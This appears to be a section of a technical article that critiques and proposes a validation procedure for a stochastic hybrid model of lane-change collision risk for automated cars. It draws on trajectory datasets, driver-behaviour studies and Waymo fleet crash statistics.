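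The collision risk depends on sideways speed. In the model, ER and EL are each moving sideways at about 0.35 metres per second when ER detects EL. In the American data, peak sideways speed during a lane change averaged between 1.0 and 1.2 metres per second, and ER detects EL near the middle of the manoeuvre, when a real car would be close to that peak. At one metre per second each, the cars would touch 0.7 to 0.8 seconds after detection. ER's reaction delay is longer than that in roughly 40% to 55% of encounters, whereas the published collision probability is at most 0.02%.

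Raising the steering gain $K_p$ from 0.0015 to about 0.004 would bring the peak sideways speed to 1.1 metres per second. The awareness range then needs correcting too, because a real sensor should detect EL from two lanes away. If ER detected EL at the start of this faster lane change, it would have about three seconds to react, and the probability of reacting too late would be a few in a million, which is within the published range. The model's lane change is too slow and its detection range is too short, but these errors largely cancel in the collision probability, so it is worth checking sideways speeds and detection distances separately as well.

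Abandoned lane changes are harder to check because researchers often delete them from the data. Lin and Bao kept only completed manoeuvres. *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (2008) discarded any lane change within five seconds of another, partly to remove aborted ones. Data cleaned this way cannot show how often drivers turn back or how long turning back takes. The model assumes that ER always turns back when its rule requires it, which is probably optimistic for a human driver.

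The remedy is to return to the raw recordings and count the cars that move towards the line and come back. The threshold for counting a movement could start from measurements by Jokhio and colleagues, who found that in undisturbed driving, cars stayed within about 0.4 metres of the lane centre, and moved sideways at no more than 0.17 metres per second, 90% of the time.

### Speed, modes and memory

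Because the model holds forward speed constant, it overstates the risk of a collision with EL and leaves out the risk that the car behind runs into ER when ER brakes. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared, as one of the reference drivers does, drops back by 6.4 metres in 1.5 seconds. That takes ER clear of a car that was level with it, whatever their lateral positions.

If speed is a variable, the tyre equations have to change, because they divide by the forward speed and fail as the car comes to a stop. The hypergame model by Chen and colleagues uses a simpler "bicycle" model, in which the heading changes at the rate $v\tan\delta/L$ for speed $v$, steering angle $\delta$ and vehicle length $L$. This model works at any speed but ignores tyre slip, so a program could use it below a few metres per second and the tyre model at higher speeds.

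A fixed list of modes can leave out a common behaviour. For *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a drone to film a busy merging section in Nanjing during morning peaks over a year. They recorded 50 crashes and 1,374 lane changes by drivers who had to get around the crashes. Many of these drivers started to move over, found the gap closing, and crept forward beside the next lane until another gap opened. ER can finish the manoeuvre or turn back, but it has no mode for waiting partway.

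Without that mode, the model probably understates how long cars stay in each other's way. A modeller can find such omissions by counting the recorded manoeuvres that no mode predicts to within its noise level. Common manoeuvres of this kind need their own mode, but the simulation can replay rare ones from the recordings.

Constant switching rates are easy to test because they produce exponentially distributed durations, whose standard deviation equals their mean. In Li and colleagues' data, lane changes to the left lasted 7.6 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of only 1.6 seconds. An exponential distribution with that mean would make 37% of lane changes shorter than the shortest one recorded. It would also produce too many very long ones, so the model could overestimate or underestimate the collision risk. A clock and a rate that grows with time, which the model already uses for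 ER's reaction, would fix this. A chain of about 22 exponential stages would also match the mean and standard deviation, but it would need 22 modes in place of one.

### The other drivers

The model is pessimistic because EL never notices ER. If both cars monitored each other, had independent Rayleigh delays and avoided a collision whenever either reacted in time, the probability that both react too late would be the square of the probability for one car. At the shortest range, 1.7 in ten thousand would become three in a hundred million. A shared fault would undo much of this gain. If the same faulty software, for example, left both cars unaware in one encounter in 100,000, the risk could not fall below that rate. A model with two aware cars therefore needs to include a common cause of failure as well as a second set of awareness variables.

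When EL is human, the modeller also needs to know how people respond to automated cars. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) estimates these responses from trial data for three types of automated vehicle. Its "response map" takes the recent motion of both vehicles and gives the human driver's acceleration after a reaction delay. Such a map could replace the assumption that EL ignores the other vehicle.

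The scene description includes human drivers around ER and EL, but the equations leave them out, so in the model ER can always return to its lane. A real driver behind ER might start to close the space as soon as ER moves over. That driver, accelerating at one metre per second squared, would gain 8 to 12 metres in the four or five seconds before ER detects EL. The model therefore makes turning back look safer than it is. Including the cars ahead of and behind ER, EL and the gap would add six vehicles and twelve variables, a position and a speed for each vehicle. A car-following formula with fitted modes could describe their motion.

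### What the sensors miss

ER always detects EL at the same range, although a lorry at one end of the gap could hide it. This assumption is optimistic too. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, define the hidden area as the part of the map that is neither visible nor filled by a known object. Their program simulates pedestrians who may step out of it. The car drives normally while it sees nobody and brakes hard when someone appears, and the share of runs without a collision is the estimated safety probability $\Psi$. The controller then accepts only actions that satisfy

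$$A\Psi \ge -\alpha\big(\Psi - (1-\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $A\Psi$ is the expected rate of change of $\Psi$, $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated risk, and $\alpha$ is an increasing linear function that is zero at zero. The safety probability may fall while it is above the target $1-\varepsilon$, but no longer once it reaches the target.

Wang and colleagues tested the controller in a simulator, which cannot show how often people step out from behind parked cars in real traffic. A simple fix for the lane-change model is to let ER become aware of EL only when nothing blocks its view.

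A visible hazard can also go unnoticed. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) gives an automated car separate states for a hazard it has detected, overlooked or detected late. The "overlooked" state lasts an average of 0.8 seconds for fast driving between intersections and 2.9 seconds for slow driving within them, and ends in an accident or late detection. ER could have the same states, with probabilities from tests of its own sensors.

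### When each plan depends on the other

Chen, Wang and colleagues also compared the lane changes after crashes with an equal number of ordinary lane changes at the same site. They counted how often at least one driver in the target lane refused to yield, usually by speeding up to close the gap.

| Type of lane change | At least one refusal | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| By choice | 22% | 10.9 s |
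| Required by the route | 29% | 12.4 s |
| After a crash | 79% | 18.5 s |

In one recorded case, two drivers in turn closed the gap and overtook the car before a third let it in. Traffic was slow, with average starting speeds between 1.3 and 4.7 metres per second, so the percentages may not hold on a fast highway.

A GSHS can treat "yielding" and "refusing" as modes of the following car, with rates that depend on the gap and the speeds. But each driver's choice also depends on a prediction of the other's. Rates fitted to recordings therefore reflect how the recorded drivers responded to each other, and they can change when one of the drivers is a new kind of automated car. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) found evidence of such a change. Human drivers seemed more likely to force Lyft's automated cars to give way, often making them brake harshly, than Waymo's, which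 drove more like humans. Making ER more cautious might therefore provoke more refusals than the fitted rates predict.

The obvious fix is to model the negotiation as a game. At each decision, the program would find a pair of plans in which neither driver has a reason to change their own, and use it to set the modes. This takes a lot of computation when a splitting method runs tens of thousands of partial simulations. The game may also have two solutions, one in which ER goes first and one in which EL does. A GSHS requires definite probabilities, so the modeller would have to estimate the probability of each solution from data.

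### Games, learned simulators and models of the mind

The hypergame model by Chen and colleagues already includes this mutual dependence and allows for a human driver misjudging the other cars' goals. They argue that rule-based models are too simple for complex situations, and that both rule-based and learned models neglect how human-driven and automated cars interact. Their evidence comes from simulations that give the automated cars correct information about where the human driver is heading.

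*How to Evaluate Human-likeness of Interaction-aware Driver Models* (2024) tested realism by asking people whether a car cutting in had a human driver. Participants judged a game-theoretic model to be human 62.5% of the time and a rule-based one 12.5% of the time. Both figures are multiples of one eighth, which would fit a panel of only eight people. Participants found a cut-in more human when the sideways speed rose and then fell, and less human when the steering changed suddenly at the start. ER's steering rule also causes a sudden change at the start, because its target jumps from one lane to the next.

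Models learned from driving logs reproduce ordinary motion well, but the logs contain few dangerous situations. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021), researchers trained a published driver model on each of 3,279 human lane changes and tested it in the same conditions. It crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases and kept unrealistic safety margins in the rest. Newer models do better. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained a network to predict both where the lane changer would go and whether the following driver would yield. Its position errors were more than 10% smaller than those of existing methods, it predicted fewer crashes where none occurred, and it also worked at other sites. These results make it a good source of yielding rates, but nearly all the drivers in its training data got through safely.

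Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, modelled how drivers react in emergencies. Their simulated driver judges distance from the apparent size of the other vehicle and cannot detect growth below a certain rate. It expects others to follow the rules, accumulates surprise when they do not, and chooses a new plan when the surprise reaches a threshold. The researchers set the parameters by hand to match human reactions to a braking car ahead and to an oncoming car that crosses the line. They then tested the model, with the same parameters, on a car that fails to yield at an intersection. The model closely reproduced when people responded, whether they braked or swerved, and how they carried out the manoeuvre.

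| Model | What it reproduces | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-change GSHS | delays, missing knowledge, abandoned plans | simulation with assumed parameters | negotiation |
| Hypergame | mutual planning, misread aims | simulation | comparison with real drivers |
| Network for lane changes after crashes | yielding, refusal, interrupted paths | drone recordings from several sites | collisions |
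| Active inference | timing and choice of evasive action | meta-analysis, road data and two simulator studies | the other vehicle does not respond |

A GSHS can borrow from the other models, for example by taking its jump rates for yielding from a network's predictions.

### A validation procedure

A fair test uses different data for fitting and for checking:

1. **Fit the parameters on one dataset.** *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) used an American project with more than 400,000 recorded lane changes. Signalling, sideways speed and duration can come from such data. ER's delay has to come from tests of the car itself.
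2. **Test the model on another dataset.** Start simulated encounters from recorded positions and speeds, then compare the distributions of near misses and of the lowest time-to-collision (TTC). Use the same formula for both, since ER's TTC ignores whether the cars reach the crossing point together.
3. **Vary whatever the data leave uncertain.** Report the range of collision probabilities that results. For ER and EL, the most important quantities are the share of missing signals, the sideways speed, the detection range and the tail of the delay. Motion noise can wait.
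4. **Compare the predicted crash rate with that of a real fleet.**

*An Intention-driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-traffic Environment* (2025) shows how the first two steps can work. It trained its model on the American I-80 recordings and then tested the model on highD. Selecting vehicles with exactly one lane change and ten seconds of data on either side left 307 training examples, which is too few to check near misses. If 1% of encounters are near misses, 307 would contain about three, and measuring their frequency to within 10% would take about 10,000 encounters.

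The second dataset also limits what the test can show. According to *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, highD covers about 45,000 kilometres of driving, all in daytime and sunshine. Its companion dataset exiD, described in *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction*, adds about 16 hours from seven German interchanges, where drivers compete for gaps more often. A model could pass the test on both datasets and still be wrong about how people drive in rain or darkness.

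### From risk per encounter to crashes per mile

The model gives a collision probability $p$ per encounter, but fleets publish crashes per mile. If a car has $n$ such encounters per mile, the crash rate is $r = np$. The table shows crashes per million miles for the highest and lowest published values of $p$.

| Miles between encounters | $p = 1.9 \times 10^{-4}$ | $p = 5.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|
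| 100 | 1.9 | 0.0054 |
| 5,000 | 0.038 | 0.00011 |
| 100,000 | 0.0019 | 0.0000054 |

For comparison, *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American average at about 2.1 police-reported crashes of all kinds per million miles. Comparing the model with this figure requires the encounter rate as well as the collision probability. At the higher $p$, this one manoeuvre would cause almost as many crashes per mile as human drivers have in total if the encounter happened every 100 miles, but only a thousandth as many if it happened every 100,000 miles.

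An analyst could estimate $n$ from trajectory recordings. The highD set contains around 5,600 complete lane changes, about one for every five miles of driving. The true rate is higher, because the camera covers only some 420 metres of road and misses the start or end of many manoeuvres. If one lane change in a thousand (an invented figure) coincided with another into the same gap from the other side, there would be about one encounter every 5,000 miles. The actual number of coincidences could be counted directly in the recordings.

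Waymo's fleet has the most published evidence. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a comparison over 7.1 million driverless miles, in which the rate of police-reported crashes was 55% below the human benchmark and the rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% below it. A 2025 extension covered 56.7 million miles and eleven groups of crash types, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports insurance results over 25.3 million miles, with 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population. By December 2025 the fleet had driven 170.7 million driverless miles.

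If all those miles had been on roads like the one in the model, with an encounter every 5,000 miles, the model would predict 6.5 collisions of this type with the higher $p$. A record of none would be strong evidence against that value. With the lower $p$, the model would predict 0.02 collisions, but a record of none would also be compatible with a risk 50 times higher. Fleet data can show that a model is much too pessimistic, but they cannot yet confirm a very low risk for a single manoeuvre. The relevant mileage is also smaller than the total, because these cars don't drive only on three-lane highways.

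The comparison can be misleading if the statistics count different things. The 55% and 80% reductions are in crashed vehicles, so a collision between two cars counts twice, whereas the national figure of 2.1 counts it once. The severity of the accidents counted matters even more. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* also gives an "accident rate" of 1.34 per 100 million miles, which appears to be a death rate and is over 150 times lower than the paper's crash rate.

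The intersection model by Popov and colleagues doesn't need to convert encounters to miles, because it simulates whole trips, including how often hazards arise. It has eight main states, which combine three conditions: at an intersection or between intersections, above or below 15 metres per second, and braking or not. Accidents can happen only in the four braking states, and they count as serious only at the higher speed. The model gives the probability of an accident over a period such as 1,000 hours. Popov and colleagues mention a target of fewer than $10^{-5}$ accidents per hour to match an average German driver. At 50 kilometres an hour, that is about 0.3 accidents per million miles.

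The model's switching rates were estimated from recordings of human driving at up to 80 kilometres an hour, assuming exponentially distributed waiting times. Rates that compete from the same state should be in proportion to the number of times each change occurs. For cars passing through an intersection fast without braking, the data contain 2,599 changes to fast driving beyond the intersection and two to braking inside it, yet the published rates are 948 and 1,800 per hour. These figures look like one divided by the average wait before each kind of change. If so, a program that reuses them would have to choose the next state from the counts first and then draw the wait. If it let all the rates compete, 25% of these cars would go on to brake inside the intersection instead of 0.06%.

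Unlike the lane-change model, which covers a single speed and road, this model shows how risk varies with operating conditions. But it doesn't represent positions or continuous motion, so it needs an accident probability for each kind of hazard as an input, whereas a GSHS would calculate that probability.

The lane-change GSHS has not been through the validation procedure because its parameters are assumptions. Hoehener and colleagues did test their yellow-light model, also a GSHS, on drivers whose data they had not used to fit it. However, all the data came from the same driving simulator, and the test measured how well the model predicted that a car would cross on red, not how often cars crash.
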